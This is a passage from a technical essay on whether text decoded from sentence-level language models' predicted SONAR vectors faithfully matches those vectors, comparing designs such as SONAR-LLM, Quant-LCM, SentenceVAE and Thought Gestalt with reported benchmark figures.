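In another example, about ageing men's hair, the correct answer was "fall out" but the model answered "thin out". One hidden layer decoded to a sentence about balding, while the output sentence that followed described a thinning hairline, which matched the model's answer more closely.

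The decoded steps may also matter less to the model's answers than they appear to. On CommonsenseQA, the two contextual models that passed vectors on directly answered 35.5% and 37.0% of questions correctly, against 35.7% for the model that wrote out its steps. But when Hwang and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the reasoning, it rated the decoded steps lower than the written ones, especially for soundness. If weaker steps lead to equally good answers, the answers probably don't depend entirely on the steps. All three accuracies are low for a test with five options, though, so there was little successful reasoning to explain.

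A similar tool for an LCM would first have to apply the output layer to a hidden layer's activations to get a vector the size of a SONAR embedding. This might work because each denoiser block adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it, so the hidden layers may use roughly the same coordinates as the final one. But SONAR's decoder would produce a sentence even if they didn't, so researchers would need to compare the results with text decoded from the same layer while the LCM was processing an unrelated document.

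*ParaScopes* (Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues, 2025) included several such comparisons. It tested whether the activations of Llama 3.2 3B, a token-based model, contain information about a paragraph the model hasn't written yet. The researchers recorded the activations at the paragraph break and read them in two ways. One was to insert the activations into a copy of the model with an otherwise blank prompt and let it generate text. The other was to train a linear map from the activations to the SONAR embedding of the next paragraph, then decode the predicted embedding with SONAR's decoder.

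GPT-4o-mini rated how well each result matched the paragraph that the model had actually written, and an embedding model measured the similarity:

| Source of the text | Cosine similarity | Related subject or closer | Some shared details | More specific shared details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank prompt | 0.20 | 4% | – | – |
| Activations in a blank copy | 0.43 | 43% | 52% | 15% |
| First five tokens revealed | 0.50 | – | 55% | 17% |
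| Activations decoded with SONAR | 0.55 | 76% | 57% | 3% |
| Full context | 0.82 | 99% | – | 79% |

The SONAR readout usually got the subject approximately right but almost never the details. Encoding and decoding the real paragraph with SONAR gave a similarity of 0.94, so SONAR's capacity wasn't the main problem. The blank copy recovered more of the details, so the activations contained at least some of them. The linear map may have missed those, and the activations may not have contained the rest.

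Pochinkov and colleagues warn that a sufficiently complex readout could infer a plan the model doesn't have, because certain topics are typically followed by certain kinds of paragraph. Their linear map reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Beating a blank prompt is also a low standard, because a blank prompt contains no information about the subject. A stronger baseline would predict the next paragraph from the text so far, without the activations.

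Pochinkov and colleagues also partly tested cause and effect. They gave the model two prompts that asked for a paragraph about cleaning a house, followed by one about either kidney disease or monster trucks. They then combined layers from the two sets of activations and inserted the result into a blank copy of the model. Layers about 60% to 80% of the way through the model had the most influence on the topic. This shows that those activations can steer a copy that has no other context. They leave open how far the original model depends on the signals they decoded.

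The blank-copy method would be easy to adapt to an LCM because only one vector per sentence has to be moved. A researcher could give an LCM a single predicted vector from some document as its entire context and let it continue, then do the same with the embedding of the decoded text. If the first continuation repeatedly returned to the villages or the flood while the second didn't, and the decoded sentence mentioned neither, the vector would have contained information about the document that was missing from the decoded text.

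## Model designs that tie the predicted vector to its text

Besides testing how well decoded text stands in for an LCM's vectors, developers could change the model so that the two can differ less. Researchers have published four kinds of design that might help, though they built them for better text, faster generation or more efficient learning. They did not report a re-encoding gap for any of these designs, so most conclusions about the readouts have to be inferred from how the designs work.

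### Training through the frozen decoder

An LCM's training loss compares vectors with vectors. SONAR-LLM also outputs one SONAR vector per sentence, in a single pass without diffusion, but its loss compares words. The training program gives the predicted vector $\hat{e}_t$ to the frozen SONAR decoder, together with the true next sentence up to some token. It then checks how much probability the decoder gives to the true token that follows:

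$$L = -\sum_t \sum_i \log p(s_{t,i} \mid s_{t,<i}, \hat{e}_t)$$

Here $s_{t,i}$ is token $i$ of sentence $t$. Training backpropagates the error through the frozen decoder to update the network that predicted the vector.

The developers trained five sizes of SONAR-LLM on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. For comparison they trained a token-based model and, with Meta's code, two kinds of LCM. They label the sizes from 39 to 900 million parameters after the token-based versions, and the largest SONAR-LLM has about 700 million trainable parameters. GPT-4o rated 512 story continuations out of 10. A separate test compared the models' third sentences with the real ones, given the first two. *SONAR-LLM* reports these results for the largest models:

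| Model | Grammar | Creativity | Coherence | Plot | ROUGE-L, third sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token-based | 9.1 | 6.2 | 8.1 | 7.0 | 39.4 |
| SONAR-LLM | 7.1 | 5.2 | 6.0 | 5.2 | 39.4 |
| Diffusion LCM | 3.9 | 5.0 | 2.9 | 2.8 | 31.2 |
| Squared-error LCM | 2.1 | 3.0 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 26.1 |

The developers also trained 1.3B models on a broader mixture of texts. On XSum summaries, SONAR-LLM had a ROUGE-L score of 18.5, compared with 12.0 for the diffusion LCM and 20.2 for the token-based model.

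The LCMs in these comparisons were smaller than Meta's and trained on far less text. Meta's 1.6B diffusion models scored within two points of a token-based model on stories, so the advantage of training through the decoder may shrink with scale.

### One vector for several sentences

SONAR-LLM's loss has no distance term. It is low whenever the decoder gives the true sentence a high probability, even if the predicted vector is far from that sentence's embedding. The vector therefore doesn't need to be close to the embedding of the text it decodes to.

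When several continuations are possible, the loss even favours a vector that isn't the embedding of any of them. If $q$ gives the true probabilities of the next sentences, the average loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim q}\left[-\log p(s \mid \hat{e})\right] = H(q) + \text{KL}\left(q \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid \hat{e})\right)$$

The entropy $H(q)$ measures how uncertain the next sentence is, and the model can't change it. The second term measures how far the decoder's probabilities are from the true ones. It is zero when they are equal, so the ideal vector makes the decoder give every possible next sentence its true probability.

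Suppose the next sentence is equally likely to describe a repair or an evacuation. Given the embedding of the repair sentence, the decoder might assign the repair a probability of 0.98 and the evacuation 0.0001, for an average loss of about 4.6. Given a different vector, it might assign each sentence 0.45, for an average loss of 0.8. Training pushes the network towards the second vector, if SONAR's space contains such a vector.

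A squared-error LCM averages the two sentences' embeddings, whereas SONAR-LLM learns to predict a point from which the decoder can begin either sentence. Once the decoder has written "Crews", it continues with the sentence about the repair because it conditions each new word on the ones it has already written. This may be why SONAR-LLM can write fairly coherent stories in one pass.

A reader who samples several sentences from the same vector should also see the alternatives in roughly the right proportions, as far as the frozen decoder can express them.

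The drawback is that the decoder prints only one of the alternatives, and the model may have no record of which one. *SONAR-LLM* describes its inference as following the same principles as the squared-error LCM's, which suggests that predicted vectors go straight back into the context. If so, the context would still contain a vector for "repair or evacuation" after the decoder had printed the repair, and the next sentence could follow from either.

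SONAR-LLM's scores are consistent with this problem. It matches the token-based model when it continues real text by a single sentence, but its longer continuations, which build on its own predictions, are less coherent. This is only weak evidence, because the two tests use different measures.

SONAR-LLM provides limited evidence that a model trained without a distance term can still predict vectors close to real embeddings. It stops when its predicted vector has a cosine similarity above 0.98 (an angle of less than about 11 degrees) with the embedding of "End of sequence.", a sentence that ends every training document. The rule apparently works, since the sample stories end well before the limit of 32 sentences. But this sentence is much easier to predict than ordinary ones, because its wording is always the same and it may be almost certain to come next at the end of a story.

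Hwang and colleagues also trained their GPT-2 model through a frozen decoder, but they added a contrastive term:

$$-\lambda \log \frac{\exp(\text{sim}(\hat{h}, h)/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(\text{sim}(\hat{h}, h_j)/\tau)}$$

This term is small when the prediction $\hat{h}$ is more similar to the embedding $h$ of the true next step than to other embeddings $h_j$. The constants $\lambda$ and $\tau$ set its weight and sharpness. It should move predictions closer to real embeddings, but it doesn't measure the distance between a prediction and the embedding of its own decoded text. Penalizing that distance directly would be harder, because choosing words is a discrete step and ordinary backpropagation doesn't work through it.

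### Letting the decoder change

SONAR-LLM also reports results from training the decoder together with the 1.3B model. Summaries didn't improve measurably, but on a task that requires finding exact numbers in long texts, accuracy rose from 21.6% to 41% after fine-tuning. The frozen decoder therefore caused many of the wrong numbers, either because it decoded good vectors badly or because the network couldn't learn which vectors would produce the right digits.

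These designs give readers more accurate numbers but remove an independent check. A model and decoder trained together can come to use vectors that decode correctly but lie far from anything SONAR's encoder would produce. Readers could then no longer use the standard decoder for a second reading, and a large re-encoding gap would no longer indicate a bad readout.

### Building vectors from a fixed set

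Barrault and colleagues note that the sentences below a given length form a "cloud of points" in SONAR's space, with no sentences in between. This was one reason for their Quant-LCM, which can output only a finite number of vectors. They built 64 *codebooks*, each a list of 8,192 vectors, from the embeddings of 15 million English web sentences. To quantize an embedding $x$, a program finds the closest entry in one codebook, subtracts it, finds the entry closest to the remainder in the next codebook, and continues through all 64. The result is a sum:

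$$x \approx c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_{64}$$

Quantizing sentence embeddings loses some of their detail. With the standard decoder, quantized embeddings of English FLORES sentences had an auto-encoding BLEU about 70% as high as the original embeddings. If the original score was near the 79.5 measured on another part of FLORES, the quantized embeddings scored about 56. Fine-tuning the decoder on quantized embeddings recovered some of the difference.

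The Quant-LCM builds the vector for a sentence by starting from zeros and adding one entry from each codebook. Barrault and colleagues trained a *discrete* version, which assigns a probability to each of a codebook's 8,192 entries, and a *continuous* version, which is trained with squared error to predict what is still missing from the vector and then picks a nearby entry. Both produced better stories than the squared-error LCM but worse ones than the diffusion models. The continuous version scored 30.9 on ROUGE-L and 0.85 on coherence, the discrete version scored 28.0 and 0.70, and the Two-Tower diffusion model scored 33.6 and 0.94.

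A finite set of vectors can still contain many that match no sentence. Imagine two codebooks with two entries each:

- **Coarse:** (1, 0) and (0, 1)
- **Fine:** (0.2, 0) and (0, 0.2)

The repair sentence is at (1.2, 0) and the evacuation sentence is at (0, 1.2), so both are exact sums of a coarse and a fine entry. But the codebooks also allow the sums (1, 0.2) and (0.2, 1), which don't match either sentence's embedding.

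With the real codebooks, the number of possible sums is

$$8{,}192^{64} = 2^{832} \approx 10^{250}$$

By common estimates, English text carries roughly one bit of information per character, so there are about $2^{200}$ plausible texts of 200 characters. Even two bits per character would give only $2^{400}$. Almost all the sums must therefore lie outside the region occupied by embeddings of real sentences. The Quant-LCM may rarely output such a vector, because it doesn't select sums at random, but its design doesn't rule this out.

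Barrault and colleagues found that for both quantized versions on all four test collections, the decoded text was further from the real next sentence than the predicted vector was. On Wikipedia, decoding raised the distance from 0.295 to 0.311 for the discrete version and lowered it slightly for Two-Tower, a diffusion model. They interpret this as a sign that the quantized predictions are less like real embeddings than the diffusion predictions are. But the rise could also come from lost detail, since quantized vectors decode less accurately even when they represent real sentences.

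One advantage of quantization for someone studying the model is that it limits how much a vector can contain beyond its text. A vector built from 64 codebook entries carries 832 bits, about a twentieth of the 16,384 bits in a stored SONAR embedding, but still more than it takes to encode a typical sentence.

The other is that the discrete version can score any sentence without the decoder. A researcher could quantize the embeddings of "300 families left" and "800 families left", then multiply the probabilities that the model gives to each sentence's entries:

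$$p(c_1, \dots, c_{64} \mid \text{context}) = \prod_{k=1}^{64} p(c_k \mid c_1, \dots, c_{k-1}, \text{context})$$

If the two results were close, the model would not strongly favor either number, whichever one the decoder wrote. The check fails if quantization gives both sentences the same entries. Barrault and colleagues report no such comparison.

A model could guarantee that every output matches a sentence by choosing from a list of real sentences. Barrault and colleagues cite an earlier model that did this for short stories, but its developers never scaled it to longer inputs or free generation.

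### Re-encoding every sentence

Decoding a predicted vector and encoding the text again also rounds the vector to one of a fixed set, but every vector in that set is the embedding of some text. If the program does this after each prediction and adds only the re-encoded vector to the context, later sentences depend on exactly the text the reader sees.

*SentenceVAE* (An, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that has to work this way. It attaches a small trained encoder and decoder for single sentences to the input and output of OPT, a family of token-based models from Meta. Barrault and colleagues point out that the system can't use a predicted vector as its next input, because its input and output vectors belong to different spaces.

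This system also splits text at commas, so its "sentences" are often only clauses. The best sentence decoder, which uses 2,048-number vectors, had a reconstruction perplexity of 1.115. This means that, given the vector and the correct earlier tokens, it assigned the correct next token a probability of about 0.90 on average (geometric mean). With 768-number vectors, the average was about 0.61.

Those figures don't show errors in word order. An and colleagues gave the system the words "One two three four five six seven eight nine ten", and even the largest version swapped seven and eight. They suspect the cause is how the network represents position. In a report about floods, a similar error could switch the number of families and the number of villages. Because the system continues from the decoded text, the reader would at least see the false claim that later sentences build on.

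Even with re-encoding, the largest version of SentenceVAE wrote 554 tokens per second, compared with 119 for the original 1.3B OPT. Its perplexity on held-out text was also much lower, at 3.84 against OPT's 15.95. The perplexity comparison probably overstates SentenceVAE's advantage, because An and colleagues trained their models on text from the same collection as the test text and apparently used OPT as released. Two of the three smallest versions had higher perplexity than OPT.

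Hwang and colleagues allow a closer look at the cost, because they ran the same models with and without re-encoding. For a solution with $R$ steps of $L$ tokens each, they estimate the cost of attention as follows, with example values for 10 steps of 15 tokens:

| Method | Attention cost grows with | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Written chain of thought | $L^2R^2$ | 22,500 |
| Re-encoded text | $L^2R + R^2$ | 2,350 |
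| Vector passed on directly | $R^2$ | 100 |

The measured differences are much smaller, because attention is only part of the computation. On Blocksworld, whose solutions are long, writing out the steps took 58.7 billion operations. Re-encoding took 52.3 billion, almost twice the 28.6 billion needed to pass on the vector. For short solutions, re-encoding may take more operations than writing out the steps, because the encoder and decoder add their own.

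The effect of re-encoding on accuracy depends on the task. Compared with passing the vector on directly, it helped most on GSM8K and slightly lowered accuracy on ProsQA. The best model with re-encoding was more accurate than a written chain of thought on ProsQA and CommonsenseQA, but three points less accurate on GSM8K and eight points less on Blocksworld. These results are for the best of four kinds of embedding on the test questions, so they are somewhat optimistic.

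Re-encoding could take less compute with a smaller encoder and decoder. Hwang and colleagues combined an encoder and decoder based on GPT-2 Small with a reasoning model based on the larger GPT-2 Medium. This combination solved 42.2% of GSM8K problems, compared with 47.7% for GPT-2 Medium with a written chain of thought. For SONAR's successor, Janeiro and colleagues trained smaller encoders to reproduce the full encoder's embeddings, so developers can switch to a smaller encoder without changing the decoder.

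Anyone with a trained LCM could run it this way without retraining. Re-encoded vectors may even suit the model better than its own predictions, since they resemble the context it was trained on. However, SONAR's errors then become part of the document. If the decoder writes "800" instead of "300", the model also continues with 800 families. Re-encoding may lose information too, as the experiment with video captions suggested.

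Re-encoding would also solve SONAR-LLM's problem with alternative continuations, because the new vector represents only the sentence the decoder generated. Re-encoding still doesn't show how the network produced that sentence.

### Learning the vectors with the language model

*Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (Borazjanizadeh and McClelland, 2025) introduces the Thought Gestalt model, which reverses the order of vector and text by writing each sentence token by token before computing its vector. The model takes this vector from the seventh of its 12 layers, at the end-of-sentence token, and stores it in a memory that holds the vectors of the latest 40 sentences. While writing the next sentence, the model can use that sentence's earlier tokens, but it can access previous sentences only through their vectors.

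The model has no separate encoder and no loss for the vectors themselves. It is trained only to predict the next token, and the error signal from later sentences travels back through the memory to the parameters that produced earlier vectors. With 85 million parameters and 50 million training tokens, it reached a perplexity of 23.2, slightly better than the 24.0 of a matching GPT-2.

The vectors matter to the model's performance. When Borazjanizadeh and McClelland blocked the error signal at the memory in a run with 30 million tokens, perplexity rose from 29.8 to 35.0, which is worse than GPT-2's 30.9 on the same data.

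Nobody has shown that these vectors can be decoded. Borazjanizadeh and McClelland did not train a decoder for them and report no test of recovering a sentence from its vector. Their training also does not favor keeping a sentence's exact wording unless it helps to predict later text.

One of their tests gives indirect evidence that sentence vectors preserve some names. The model reads "The son of Michael is John." and must complete "The son of Michael is". Its only access to the name John is through the earlier sentence's vector. GPT-2, which can access the earlier words directly, gave the right name a higher probability, but both models improved at almost the same rate with more training data.

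Another test reversed the question to "The father of John is". After 50 million training tokens, the Thought Gestalt model still gave the wrong name, John, about three times the probability of the right one. The test can't show whether the vector lost the relation between the two people or the model copied John from the question.

A researcher could try embedding inversion by training a new decoder on many pairs of sentences and their vectors. The model's own decoder wouldn't work because it is trained to generate the next sentence, not to reproduce the last one. Inversion would also be less straightforward than for SONAR, since each vector reflects the earlier sentences too. The same sentence would have different vectors in different documents, and a decoder might recover part of the context along with the sentence.

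Reading what the Thought Gestalt model wrote requires no decoder, and anyone with the weights and the text can recompute all the vectors. But not everything in the vectors appears in the text. After a sentence about a flooded substation, the vector might also represent the inference that the villages have no power. Ordinary LCM training does little to encourage storing such unstated conclusions, whereas Thought Gestalt training encourages it because anything in a vector that helps predict later sentences lowers the loss.

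### The four designs compared

The table covers only how the vector relates to its text and what later sentences depend on, because none of the designs reveals the computation inside the network.

| Design | Does the text match the vector? | What do later sentences depend on? | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training through the decoder (SONAR-LLM) | Training makes the true sentence likely, but the vector may stand for several sentences | Apparently the predicted vector, including what the text omits | Coherence of 6.0, against 8.1 for a token-based model |
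| Fixed set of vectors (Quant-LCM) | Not guaranteed, since most possible vectors match no sentence | The quantized vector, which can carry at most 832 bits | About 30% of the reconstruction score |
| Re-encoding every sentence (SentenceVAE, Hwang and colleagues) | Not guaranteed, but the program discards the predicted vector | The decoded text | Nearly twice the computation of passing on the vector, on Blocksworld |
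| Jointly learned vectors (Thought Gestalt) | The model computes the vector from the text, but no decoder exists to check its content | Vectors that anyone with the model can recompute from the text | None in perplexity at small scale |
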